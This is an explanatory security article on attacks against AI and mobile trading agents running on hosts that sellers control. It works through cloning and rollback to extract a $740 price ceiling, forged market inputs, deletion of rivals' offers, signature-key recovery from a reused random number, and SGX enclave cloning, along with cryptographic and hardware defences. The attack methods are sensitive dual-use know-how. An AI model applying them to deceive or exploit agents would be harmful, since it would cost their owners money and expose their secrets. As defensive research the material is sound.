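# Man-in-the-middle and simulated-environment attacks on AI trading agents

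## What an agent can know about the machine that runs it

A trading agent is a program that buys, sells or negotiates for a person or a firm. In the 1990s researchers expected small shopping programs to travel from one shop's server to the next, comparing prices and closing deals on the spot. Newer agents are built around a large language model and reach the market through web services. Both kinds rely entirely on data that passes through equipment other people may control. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone placed between two parties reads, alters or replaces their messages. In a simulated-environment attack, the attacker invents the agent's inputs so that the agent acts as if it were in the real market.

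### Owner, agent, host, counterparty

The owner is the person or firm the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the trade. The host is the machine that runs the agent and whoever controls it. The host is sometimes a cloud company with no stake in the deal and sometimes the counterparty, in which case a buyer's agent, for example, bargains while running on the seller's computer.

Trust can fail in the channel, at the host, or in the agent itself. *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, 2003) uses a similar division for agents that move between computers. Channel attacks are the familiar kind. An attacker on the network can change a "sell" message to "buy", or record a buy order and resend it so that the agent buys more than its owner wanted. Both examples come from *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and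 Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, which withdrew it in 2018.

A host has far more power than a network attacker. It can watch every instruction the agent executes, including those that carry out its negotiating strategy, and as Jansen and Karygiannis point out, it can run the agent on a doctored virtual machine without the agent's knowledge. They were writing about programs that travel between hosts, but the problem remains for today's agents. Owners could in principle run agents on their own machines, but *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that most rely on outside providers, who can swap the model, change the inputs or write the agent's output. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

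An agent may be the weak point when it comes from somebody else. Claessens and colleagues thought this problem fairly easy compared with that of malicious hosts, because a host can confine a foreign program to a sandbox, a restricted area with few privileges. A sandbox does protect the machine from damage by limiting which files the program can touch, but it doesn't control whose interests the program serves when it bargains.

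### Ten runs to find $740

Suppose an owner wants a machine part and sends a buying agent to a seller's server. The agent carries a secret reservation price (the worst price at which it will still trade) of $740, and it accepts any quote at or below that. The market price is $600.

If the agent's price ceiling is readable in memory, the seller can simply read it. Even if the owner has scrambled the program well enough that the seller can't interpret it, the seller can still save the agent's state on arrival, start a copy, quote an invented price, record the answer, then discard the copy and start another. If the seller knows only that the ceiling is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024, it can choose each quote to halve the remaining possibilities.

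| Run | Invented quote | Answer | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | accepts | $513 to $1,024 (512) |
| 2 | $769 | refuses | $513 to $768 (256) |
| 3 | $641 | accepts | $641 to $768 (128) |
| 4 | $705 | accepts | $705 to $768 (64) |
| 5 | $737 | accepts | $737 to $768 (32) |
| 6 | $753 | refuses | $737 to $752 (16) |
| 7 | $745 | refuses | $737 to $744 (8) |
| 8 | $741 | refuses | $737 to $740 (4) |
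| 9 | $739 | accepts | $739 or $740 (2) |
| 10 | $740 | accepts | $740 (1) |

Ten runs always suffice, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. The seller then quotes $740 to the copy that counts and collects $140 more than the market price. (In this trace the tenth copy has already said yes to $740, so the seller could just keep that one.)

A clone is an extra running copy of an agent, with the same code and saved state. A rollback restarts a single agent from an older saved state, and it works equally well for the seller. Neither takes special skill any more, since developers of AI agents routinely do both for honest reasons, to undo a mistake or to try several approaches to a task and keep the best. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) restored a running agent's files and memory in 1.86 milliseconds on average and started up to 64 copies from one saved state. With 64 copies at a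 time, the seller needs two batches instead of ten runs. The first batch narrows 1,024 possible ceilings to at most 16, and 15 more copies settle the rest. Rollback is even easier for an agent that only reads and writes text, because the operator only has to delete the end of its prompt history.

Cloning and rollback can each produce a fork, meaning one agent with two incompatible histories. For example, if an agent with $1,000 is cloned, each clone could pay $740 to a different seller. Each clone's records would then show $260 left, although together they had spent $1,480. Developers also use "fork" for a deliberate branch that explores an alternative, as in *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' work. Such a fork isolates local files and processes without outside help, but the branches' effects on a remote service can be separated only if that service supports branches.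 A dishonest host faces the same limit, so a bank that keeps one ledger will notice the second $740 payment.

### What the example assumes

The attack works only if four conditions hold. The agent's answer must depend only on the quote and a fixed ceiling, and the agent must have no independent knowledge of the $600 market price. Test runs must leave no trace outside the seller's control, and the seller must be able to discard a copy's acceptance without delivering the goods. An owner can try to break any of these conditions, but the obvious fixes help less than one might hope.

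Randomising the agent's answers, the first defence to try, doesn't stop the seller from finding its ceiling. If the agent answers wrongly one time in ten, the seller can put each of the ten quotes to nine copies and go with the majority. Those ninety runs find the ceiling with less than a 1 percent chance of any error. The noise also hurts the owner, because if the agent accepts $900 one time in ten, the seller needs only ten copies on average to find one that accepts, and keeps that copy. An owner who randomises should therefore do so only towards refusal. This makes the seller run more copies but doesn't change the final price, since the seller can discard a copy that refuses $740 and try others until one accepts.

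Bargaining over several rounds helps more, because the agent's reply may now depend on the whole sequence of offers. If the seller can choose among 1,024 prices in each of three rounds, there are about a billion sequences, so ten runs are no longer guaranteed to be enough. But the seller needs to find only one sequence that ends in a high price, and can save the agent after each round, explore a few continuations and roll back from the bad ones. Much of the demand for fast rollback comes from this kind of tree search. Rules such as "walk away after three insulting offers" fail completely, because the count of insults is part of the agent's state, and rolling the agent back to before the first insult resets the count to zero.

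If an agent running on the seller's server checks the market before accepting an offer, the seller answers the query. The seller can make $740 look like a bargain by inventing three rivals that quote $760, $775 and $790.

### Why no test from the inside settles it

To generalise that last step, we can write an agent's output as *y* = *F*(*c*, *s*, *x*, *r*), where *c* is its code, *s* its saved state, *x* the inputs it receives and *r* the random numbers it draws. This form fits language-model agents as well as older ones. Grigor and colleagues define the core of a language-model agent as a probabilistic function of its transcript, which is all the text it has received and written so far.

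Now suppose the host supplies all four. It records what the agent receives in the real market, then starts a copy of the agent and supplies the same things again. At the first step the original and the copy have the same code, state, input and random numbers, so they produce the same output and move to the same next state, and the same happens at every later step. Any test the agent might run to detect a simulation is part of *F*, so it returns the same result in both places. If the random numbers come from somewhere the host cannot reach, individual results may differ, but their probabilities do not. The test then reports a simulation as often in the real market as in a perfect simulation, so it cannot distinguish the two.

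The argument applies to perfect copies, but real simulations can be sloppy. An agent might detect a fake market if its prices never move or its web pages lack half their links. Such checks make the seller's job harder, but they don't assure the owner that the market is real, because a careful simulation would pass them too.

Cryptographic signatures limit what a host can fake, sometimes by a lot, but they require an honest party elsewhere, code the host can't change, and random numbers it can't choose. The agent can't provide any of these by itself. Suppose the owner builds in the public key of an independent price service, and the agent accepts only quotes signed by that service. A seller who controls the host can't forge a quote, but can withhold today's and deliver a genuine one from a week when prices were higher. The agent can't detect the substitution if its only clock comes from the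 host. The agent could require the signature to cover a fresh random number as well. But if the host supplies that number, the seller can choose it in advance, get a signed quote for it on a day when prices are high, and give both to the agent later. If the seller can also rewrite the agent's code, they can delete the signature check.

### Encryption in transit

Encryption protects an agent while it crosses the network, but not from the host that runs it. Claessens and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the owner signs the agent and encrypts it with the receiving host's public key. Someone who intercepts the agent can't read it, but the host holds the matching private key and has to decrypt the program to run it. In the $740 example, the seller is the intended recipient, so encryption hides the ceiling from everyone except the one party who wants to exploit it. Giving the agent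 its own decryption key doesn't help, because the host can read the memory where the key is stored.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes three states of data: in transit over a network, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption covers only the first two, so a trading agent's ceiling, the most it will pay, is exposed while the processor works on it. Researchers have tried to prevent this exposure with software alone, for instance by having the host compute a function it cannot read. But Algesheimer and colleagues argued in *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (2001) that if the host is to receive any output, securing the program requires at least a minimally trusted third party.

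### Sealed execution

Hardware makers offer another approach, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering a program's memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing data in use and from changing the running code. "Outsiders" here can include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the building. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A program running inside Intel SGX, one of the most studied TEE designs, is called an enclave.

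A TEE does not stop the host from switching the program off. An attacker can still extract some information, for example by measuring how long a calculation takes or how much power it draws. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that defences against rollback and replay vary from chip to chip. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Secrecy is of little use if the owner cannot tell a real enclave from a seller's program imitating one. The owner can check with an attestation, which is a statement of which program runs in which TEE, signed with a key rooted in the hardware. The statement identifies the program by its measurement. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), an account of SGX by Intel engineers, describes the measurement as a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of everything loaded into the enclave,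 meaning the contents, position and security settings of each memory page. Changing one instruction changes the fingerprint. The party that checks an attestation before trusting the program is the verifier, and in a simple trade that is the owner.

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it also needs a safe way to save data. Sealing encrypts the data with a key that depends on both the program and the processor, so only the same program on the same processor can read it back. SGX also offers a looser setting that lets other programs from the same developer read the data. This helps with upgrades but is a poor choice for an owner who does not trust the developer's other products. Under either setting, an old sealed file opens as readily as a new one, because sealing has no built-in check that the data is current, as Briongos and Soriente (2023) stress in *No Forking Way*.

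### Secrets come last

All of this protects the $740 only if the owner carries out the steps in the right order. Anati and colleagues' principle is that the software ships without sensitive data. Their procedure, applied to the buying agent, works as follows.

1. The seller's server loads the agent into an enclave. The agent has no ceiling yet, no payment details and no signing key. The processor measures it as it loads.
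2. The owner sends a challenge that contains a nonce, a random number never used before.
3. Inside the enclave, the agent generates a new pair of keys. It asks the processor for a report that ties the public key and its response to the challenge to the agent's measurement.
4. A special Intel enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The owner checks the signature and whether Intel has revoked the key, then compares the measurement with that of the program the owner meant to send. The owner also checks the response to the nonce.
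6. Only now does the owner encrypt the ceiling and the payment details with the agent's new public key and send them. The agent decrypts them inside the enclave and seals them for later use.

The nonce stops a seller from replaying an attestation recorded last month, before it replaced the program. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that a signed nonce proves the statement is newer than the challenge. This matters because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. The public key has to be inside the signed statement because a man-in-the-middle could otherwise pass along the genuine attestation with its own key and read the ceiling when the owner sent it. If the owner sent the ceiling with the program in step 1, the seller could run the program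 on an ordinary processor instead of in the enclave and go back to the ten quotes. Even when the steps are done in the right order, attackers have beaten attestation by relaying a genuine statement from a different machine and by using physical access to the hardware to forge one.

When it works, the procedure removes three of the four ingredients from the host's control. The code matches what the owner measured, the state is hidden, and the random numbers can come from a processor instruction. The inputs still arrive through the seller's network cable. Attestation lets the owner verify which program is running, but the program can't use it to check whether the prices it receives are real.

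A language-model agent cannot sense whether it is in a TEE. Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that its model does the same arithmetic inside one as outside, so its only evidence is text in its prompt or from its tools. They had ten models play the agent of an inventor dealing with a curious buyer. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.303 when agents were told in the prompt that there was no TEE, and 0.445 when they were told that there was one. Adding a tool that showed a passed attestation raised the average to 0.468, while one that showed a failed attestation lowered it to 0.091. None of the agents ran in a TEE, and the attestation results were made up. Only the text differed, and a host that controls the text can choose whichever version suits it.

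## Shopping agents on hostile machines in the 1990s

In the 1990s, laptops and phones had slow, expensive connections and spent much of their time offline. Researchers hoped to solve this with mobile agents, programs that can stop on one computer and resume on another. The owner would connect briefly, send the agent out and disconnect. The agent would run on one shop's server, collect an offer, move to the next shop with its code and data, and report back when the owner reconnected. Claessens and colleagues write that in 1999 several researchers expected to see such agents on the internet within a few years.

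Some agents would only gather offers, but those that would also buy had to carry a way to spend the owner's money, such as card details or a signing key.

### What a dishonest shop could do

Borselius (2003), in *Multi-agent system security for mobile communication*, lists the threats to a buying agent running on a shop's server. The shop could read the agent's maximum price, rewrite the owner's requirements to favour its own product, or send the agent on a route that avoids competitors. It could also learn its rivals' bids without breaking any encryption, by holding the agent back and sending them a fake one with the same shopping list and an invented owner. Once the rivals have quoted their prices to the fake agent, the shop undercuts the best offer and releases the real one. The owner might notice only that the agent had stayed a long time at one stop.

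A shop could re-run an agent to learn more than its price ceiling. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, a late-1990s paper by Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, considers an agent that carries the details of several credit cards and reveals only the one it pays with. A shop can claim to accept only the first card, record its number, reset the agent to its initial state and claim to accept only the second. It can collect every number this way without understanding the agent's code or delivering any goods.

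Some defences aimed to catch a cheating host afterwards. Hohl (2000), in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, analyses several of them, including Giovanni Vigna's execution traces. Each host logs the outside data that the agent receives, and signs a hash of the log and a hash of the agent's final state. A suspicious owner can later request the log, run the agent again on the same data and compare the results. This exposes a host that changed the agent's code or memory, but not one that only read them or supplied false data. If the shop falsely tells the agent that a rival charges $775, the log records $775 and the second run produces the same result as the first.

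### Deleting a rival's offer

An agent that visits several shops also has to protect earlier offers from later shops. Signatures stop a shop from altering a rival's offer, and encrypting each offer with the agent owner's public key stops the shop from reading it, but the shop can still delete it. In *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998) proposed linking the offers in a chain, where each entry depends on the previous one and on the identity of the next shop. Each shop also creates and certifies a signing key for its successor, so a stranger can't simply join the chain.

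Suppose an agent collects offers of $660, $650, $580, $600 and $640 for an air ticket from five sellers, in that order. Seller 5, which is colluding with seller 2, would win if the offers from sellers 3 and 4 disappeared. It can't read those offers, but it can guess that having fewer competitors would help.

1. The agent arrives at seller 5 with four encrypted entries. Seller 5 could cut out entries 3 and 4, but entry 2 names seller 3 as the next stop, so the owner would notice the gap.
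2. Seller 5 therefore sends the first part of the chain back to seller 2.
3. Seller 2 writes a new entry 2, which offers the same $650 but names seller 5 as the next stop. It also certifies a signing key for seller 5.
4. Seller 5 adds its $640 offer and sends the agent home.

In this truncation attack, the owner receives a chain of three entries with valid signatures and buys at $640, although $580 was available. A seller that the agent visits twice can carry out the attack without an accomplice, because it can fill both roles.

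*Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* (Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, 2004) describes a series of repairs and new attacks. In an earlier scheme by Bennet Yee, the agent authenticated each offer with a fresh secret key and then destroyed the key. A dishonest host could copy the keys before they were destroyed, then alter offers when the agent came back or reached an accomplice. The 1998 chain fixed that weakness but was vulnerable to the two-seller attack. In 2002 Cheng and Wei added a counter-signature, which each seller must get from the previous seller before passing the agent on. Seller 2 then cannot replace its entry without help from seller 1, which is supposed to counter-sign only once.

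Their scheme failed on routes with a loop. Suppose the agent goes from seller 2 to seller 3 and back to seller 2. As seller 3's predecessor, seller 2 counter-signs seller 3's entry and certifies its temporary key. When the agent returns, seller 2 can forge a new version of that entry with a key it made itself, then use this key to counter-sign its own new entry. In Zhou and colleagues' repair, each seller signs its temporary key a second time, inside the part of the entry that only the owner can decrypt. The owner then sees two different keys for seller 3 and knows that somebody cheated.

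The repaired scheme resists two conspirators but not three. In the example, sellers 1, 2 and 5 could still work together to delete the offers between them. Zhou and colleagues write that their protocol extends easily to larger conspiracies, but the owner would still have to guess how many sellers might collude. Borselius suggests a simpler approach, in which the owner sends a separate agent to each shop or has one agent return home after every visit, so that a shop never holds its rivals' offers. This creates more traffic, and saving traffic was one of the reasons for using mobile agents. Borselius would therefore dispatch the agents from a trusted machine on the fixed network.

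Chained offers suit only an agent that carries them back to its owner. Only the owner can decrypt the entries, so the agent can't compare them, and giving it the decryption key would also give the key to the host. An agent that chooses an offer and pays while on the host has to use its secrets on a machine whose operator is trying to steal them.

### Hiding the program from its host

Yee wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* (1997) that software agents had no hope of keeping cryptographic keys secret, because a malicious server sees their complete internal state. Many researchers concluded that only tamper-resistant hardware could help. Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin disagreed in 1998, pointing out that a host can carry out a calculation without being able to read it.

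In their approach, computing with encrypted functions, the owner has a secret function *f* and the host has an input *x*. The owner encrypts the function and sends *E*(*f*). The host applies it to *x* and returns the encrypted result, which the owner decrypts to get *f*(*x*). This is possible with encryption schemes that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For example, let *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 7, where 3 and 7 are the owner's secrets. The host receives *E*(3) and *E*(7), and can combine two encrypted numbers into the encryption of their sum. If its input is 10, it combines ten copies of *E*(3) to get *E*(30), then adds *E*(7) and returns *E*(37), without ever seeing the 3, the 7 or the 37.

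In 2000, Hohl noted that the method worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, and that a protected agent couldn't give an untrusted host a readable answer. In 2009, Craig Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption removed the first restriction in principle. The second matters more for trade, because a seller needs to know whether the agent has accepted. If only the owner can read the agent's answers, the agent has to return to the owner, or at least send the owner a message, before it can close a deal.

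Hohl's own proposal, the time-limited black box, aimed to protect an agent only temporarily. The owner scrambles the agent's code so that analysing it takes a long time, and gives the agent an expiry date that falls before an attacker could finish. This could work for any program, and the answers could be readable. Hohl listed three open problems: whether scrambling could be made hard enough to undo, how to calculate a safe expiry date, and how much the protection would slow the agent down. Someone other than the host, such as a bank that rejects late payments, must also enforce the date, because the host can set its own clock back.

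In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Endsuleit and Mie, 2002) treated this as the end of the search for a general scrambling compiler. The proof leaves open whether a particular shopping agent could stay unreadable for a few days. Even that wouldn't protect its price ceiling from the ten quotes, because they take only seconds. An expiry date short enough to prevent them would be impractical.

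### A signature tied to the owner's limits

Signing a purchase is a narrower task than hiding a whole program. If the agent carries the owner's private key, the host can copy the key and sign anything. Sander and Tschudin proposed an undetachable signature, which combines the signing step with a function that limits the kind of message the agent may sign. The host can run the combination but can't extract the signing step for other uses. *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* (Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson, 2002) reports that Sander and Tschudin's own version proved insecure. In 2000, Panayiotis Kotzanikolaou and colleagues found a version that appears to be sound, based on the standard signature method RSA.

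An RSA key consists of a public exponent *e*, a private exponent *d* and a modulus *n*, which is the product of two secret primes. The owner chooses the exponents so that raising a number to the power *d*, then to the power *e*, gives the original number back. All results are remainders after division by *n*, written "mod *n*". To sign a number, the owner raises it to the power *d*, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*.

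Before sending the agent, the owner writes down their identity and limits, such as "one machine part, at most $740", and computes *h*, a hash of this text. The owner also computes *k* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, which is an ordinary signature on *h*. The agent carries the text, *h* and *k*, but not *d*.

To close a deal, the host computes *x*, a hash of its bid together with the names of the buyer and the seller. It then raises both numbers to the power *x*. The result is the pair (*h*^*x*, *k*^*x*), and the second number is a valid signature on the first because the order of exponents doesn't matter:

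*k*^*x* = (*h*^*d*)^*x* = (*h*^*x*)^*d* mod *n*

A bank that receives the pair recomputes *h* from the limits and *x* from the bid. It then checks that (*k*^*x*)^*e* equals *h*^*x* and that the bid is within the limits.

This example uses numbers so small that anyone could break the key. Let *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, and suppose the limits hash to *h* = 2. The owner computes *k* = 2^27 mod 55 = 18. If the host's bid hashes to *x* = 4, the host can compute the pair 2^4 = 16 and 18^4 mod 55 = 36 without using *d*. The bank computes 36^3 mod 55 and gets 16, so it accepts the signature.

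A host that wants looser limits, such as "at most $5,000", needs a different hash *h′* and the owner's signature on it, *h′*^*d*, which the host can't produce without *d*. Raising *k* to various powers gives it signatures only on powers of *h*, and with a good hash function it has no practical way to find a text whose hash is *h* raised to an exponent it knows.

The host can still sign any bid within the limits. The limits travel in readable form because the bank has to compare the bid with them. A seller who reads "at most $740" can write a bid for exactly $740, sign it and collect the money without running the agent. The seller can also sign a second bid. In the small example, a bid with *x* = 6 gives the pair (9, 4), which is also valid. Borselius acknowledges both weaknesses. The scheme caps what a dishonest seller can take at the owner's limit, so the owner should set that limit close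 to the expected price, at the risk of missing a purchase if prices rise.

Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson reached much the same result using only well-tested cryptography, which makes their version the safer choice in practice. The owner creates a new key pair for the agent and signs a short-lived certificate that states the agent's limits. The host can steal the agent's private key, but nobody should accept a signature that breaks those limits or arrives after the certificate expires. This version too lets the host sign the worst deal the limits permit.

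Two other proposals were meant to control what happens within the limits. *Undetachable threshold signatures* describes how to split the signing power among several agents on different hosts. If any three of five agents must sign, one dishonest seller can't force a $740 purchase while the other four agents know of a $600 offer. The owner has to trust that at most two of the five hosts are working together. Claessens and colleagues describe a one-time signature scheme in which the host signs with its own keys, and signing twice reveals its private keys to everyone. This discourages double sales, but a host can still search for a secret price ceiling by trying bids in private and submitting only the best one.

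### One input and no more

Encryption alone can't prevent private trials, because a host that can read an encrypted agent's answers can still try the ten quotes on it. Algesheimer and colleagues made this point in 2001, and added that the host can then send the owner whichever result it prefers.

Their solution uses garbled circuits, a method Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. The owner turns the agent into a scrambled circuit and creates two random keys for each bit of the input, one for 0 and one for 1. A host with exactly one key for each bit can compute the output for that input and no other. A whole-dollar price from $1 to $1,024 fits into ten bits, so there are twenty keys. A seller with one key for each bit could test only one price. With all twenty keys, the seller could test all 1,024, so the protection depends on who hands out the keys.

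Algesheimer and colleagues gave this job to an independent online service. The agent carries the keys in encrypted form, and the host asks the service to decrypt the ones that match its quote. The service must refuse to decrypt the second key of any pair. Because the service sees only random numbers, it learns neither the quote nor the ceiling, and one service can work for many unrelated applications. The owner has to trust the service not to conspire with the host. Gunupudi, Tate and Xu (2006) tested the protocol in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Protocols in SAgent*.

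To avoid relying on a trusted party, Endsuleit and Mie spread the trust over many hosts. A group of agents on different machines shares the secret data and computes jointly, so a host that re-runs its own agent gains nothing unless enough of the others take part. But more than two thirds of the hosts must be honest at any time, which is a demanding assumption if the hosts are the shops themselves.

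Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), replaced the online service with a small physical device. A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice and then becomes useless. Software alone can't achieve this, because the user can copy it before running it and then run the copy. Their device, a one-time memory, stores the two keys for one input bit. When the user enters 0 or 1, the device releases the matching key, flips an internal switch, and from then on returns only an error. A ten-bit price needs ten of these devices, but the scrambled circuit can be ordinary, copyable software.

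The devices can be very simple. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nobody can reset the switch and that a key the device never touches doesn't leak. They considered a fully shielded processor, which could count its runs, but thought it too complex and too exposed to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as power use. But nobody sells the simple device either. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, attributes this to the lack of suitable hardware and describes an attempt to build one-time programs from the security hardware in phones and cloud services.

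With a one-time agent, the seller of the machine part can make only one quote. It can quote $700 and risk losing the sale if the agent's ceiling is lower, but it can't try other prices to find the ceiling. Goldwasser and colleagues also define programs that run a fixed number of times, but an owner who allowed ten runs would again let the seller try ten quotes. A limit on runs also doesn't stop the seller from inventing rivals' prices.

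### The case for a sealed box

Claessens and colleagues reviewed the field in 2003, before one-time programs existed, and concluded that efficient and secure transactions on untrusted hosts remained "a very challenging research question". They recommended combining methods and giving an agent only as much money as the purchase should cost. They also questioned whether an agent needed to pay on an untrusted host at all, since wireless connections were getting faster and the purchase comes last in many applications. The agent could find the best offer and leave the payment to its owner.

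Wilhelm and colleagues had already proposed a hardware solution, a complete computer in a tamper-proof case that a shop would buy and connect to its own server. Each unit generates its own private key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. An agent's owner who trusts the manufacturer checks the certificate and encrypts the whole agent, including its secrets, so that only that unit can decrypt it. The shop can pass data in and out of the unit but can't look inside.

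Trusted hardware moves the owner's trust from the shop to the manufacturer, which Wilhelm and colleagues preferred for practical reasons. They expected a few hundred manufacturers and millions of operators, so experts could inspect the manufacturers far more easily. A manufacturer would also have a reputation to lose and no access to the data in its customers' units. An unknown shop could then win customers by buying a trusted unit. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that attackers cannot open the unit's case. Wilhelm and colleagues admitted that an attacker with enough time and money might do so, and suggested video surveillance and surprise inspections. The lack of a market was a more immediate problem. In 2000 Hohl observed that nobody made such devices because no commercial application needed them, and Claessens and colleagues still thought trusted hardware too expensive for many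 uses.

The box also needs a defence against re-running. A shop can keep a copy of the encrypted agent, load it into the box and obtain the first credit card number, then load the copy again and ask for the second. It can do this without breaking the encryption or opening the box. Wilhelm and colleagues proposed giving the box a reliable clock and a small permanent memory, and giving the agent a lifetime of a few days. On arrival the agent checks that it hasn't expired and searches the memory for its identity. If it finds an entry, it stops. Otherwise it records its identity and starts work. The box can erase the entry once the agent's lifetime is over, because by then no copy will run.

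The same check would stop the ten quotes, because the second copy would find the first one's entry. But it works only if the shop can't erase or restore the unit's memory and every copy has to run on the same unit. Wilhelm and colleagues met the second condition by encrypting the agent for one unit and programming it to refuse a transfer to any other.

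## Running two copies of a sealed agent

A trusted execution environment hides an agent's memory from the host, but the host still decides when the agent starts, which saved file it receives and how many copies of it run. A seller with this control can use it against the agent and, in some cases, work out the agent's signing key.

### One random number, two signatures

Suppose the buying agent signs its orders with the Schnorr scheme, a standard method simple enough to work by hand. The agent has a secret key *x*. For each order it draws a secret random number *k* and publishes a value *R*, which it computes from *k* in a way that nobody can reverse. A hash of *R* and the order gives a number *c*, the challenge. The agent then publishes

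*s* = *k* + *c*·*x* mod *q*

where *q* is a public prime. Anyone can check the result with the agent's public key. A seller who has one signature knows *c* and *s*, but that is one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *x*.

The seller takes a snapshot, a copy of the running machine's complete state, just after the agent has drawn *k*. The seller gets the agent to sign an order for one part, then restarts the machine from the snapshot and gets it to sign an order for two parts. Both runs use the same *k*, but the orders differ, so the challenges differ. Suppose *q* = 101, *x* = 37 and *k* = 20, and the challenges are 5 and 9.

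- One part: *s* = 20 + 5·37 = 205, which leaves 3 after division by 101.
- Two parts: *s* = 20 + 9·37 = 353, which leaves 50.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes *k* and leaves 50 − 3 = (9 − 5)·*x*, or 4*x* = 47 mod 101. Since 4·37 = 148 = 101 + 47, the key is 37. Real keys are far longer, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time. The seller can tell that *k* has repeated because both signatures contain the same *R*. The attack would also work with an encrypted snapshot, because the seller only has to restart it, not read it.

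### Snapshots in practice

Virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine, offer snapshots as a standard feature. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that widely used software of the time failed when restarted from a snapshot.

Ristenpart and Yilek began with web browsers, which security experts advised people to run in a virtual machine so they could undo an infection. They loaded a browser, took a snapshot of the virtual machine, visited one secure site, restarted from the snapshot and visited another. Firefox sent both sites the same secret, from which each side computes the session's encryption keys, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. One site could therefore decrypt any traffic it intercepted between the user and the other. Chrome on Linux did the same if it had opened a secure page before the snapshot.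 Internet Explorer, Safari and the Windows version of Chrome never sent two different sites the same secret.

The server experiment tried to recover a long-term key. The web server Apache can sign with DSA, and as with Schnorr, an attacker can compute the key from two signatures that share a random number. For each set-up, Ristenpart and Yilek restarted the server five times from one snapshot and compared the ten possible pairs of runs. With the virtual-machine software VirtualBox, all ten pairs contained signatures that shared a random number. With VMware, the number of such pairs ranged from zero to six. Apache mixed the current time into its random numbers, but the restarted server often answered visitors before it had corrected its clock, so a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second could reach it at the same clock reading in two runs.

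Asking the operating system for new random numbers after every restart may not help, because the snapshot also contains the operating system's generator. Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues found in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* that the Linux generator could repeat itself too. They switched off a security feature that shuffles the layout of memory, took 30 snapshots of a machine that was about to create an RSA key, and restarted each one twice. In 23 cases, both restarts produced the same private key. With the feature on, one snapshot in 27 gave two keys that shared a prime, which is enough to break both.

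*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how E2B, a service that runs AI agents in isolated cloud machines, can start several machines from one snapshot of files and memory. If an agent's process holds the state of a random number generator when the snapshot is taken, every new machine starts with that same state.

### Protecting the key

The agent can avoid repeating *k* by computing it instead of drawing it at random. If *k* is a hash of the secret key and the order, two different orders give different values of *k*, and a second run on the same order reproduces the same signature. The signature scheme Ed25519 uses a similar method. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a more general method called hedging, in which the software hashes the random number it was given together with all the other inputs, including the message and the key, and uses the result in place of the random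 number. Hedging slows the software only slightly, and signatures remain unforgeable even if an attacker chose the original random number.

Hashing the order doesn't help when the agent has to publish *R* before it learns the challenge, as when it proves its identity in a live exchange. The seller can wait for *R*, send the challenge 5, roll the agent back and send 9. Ran Canetti and colleagues introduced resettable protocols in 2000 to deal with this. The seller must first send a commitment, a value that fixes its challenge without revealing it. The agent computes *k* from that commitment and a secret of its own. After a rollback, the seller can either send the same commitment, which limits it to the same challenge, or send a new one, which makes the agent use a new *k*.

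These methods keep the key secret, but two copies of the agent can still sign two different orders, and ten copies can answer ten different quotes. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this because the agent is designed to answer quotes.

### Many enclaves, one sealed file

Intel SGX blocks the most direct way of copying a running agent. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and tracks which page belongs to which enclave, so the operating system can't copy a page from one enclave into another. The snapshot attack on *k* therefore fails unless the agent has sealed *k*, or the seed it computes *k* from, to disk. A different processor can't decrypt a sealed file.

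On the same machine, however, the operator can start as many enclaves from the same program as the hardware has room for. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that all these enclaves have the same measurement, so the processor gives them the same sealing key. Once the owner has sent a secret to one attested enclave and that enclave has sealed it, all the others can unseal it. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no way to tell them apart.

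This lets the seller use the ten quotes again. The seller follows the owner's attestation procedure honestly and waits until the agent has sealed its $740 ceiling, then starts a new enclave from the same sealed file for each quote. The agent's memory stays secret throughout, but the seller learns the ceiling from the agent's answers.

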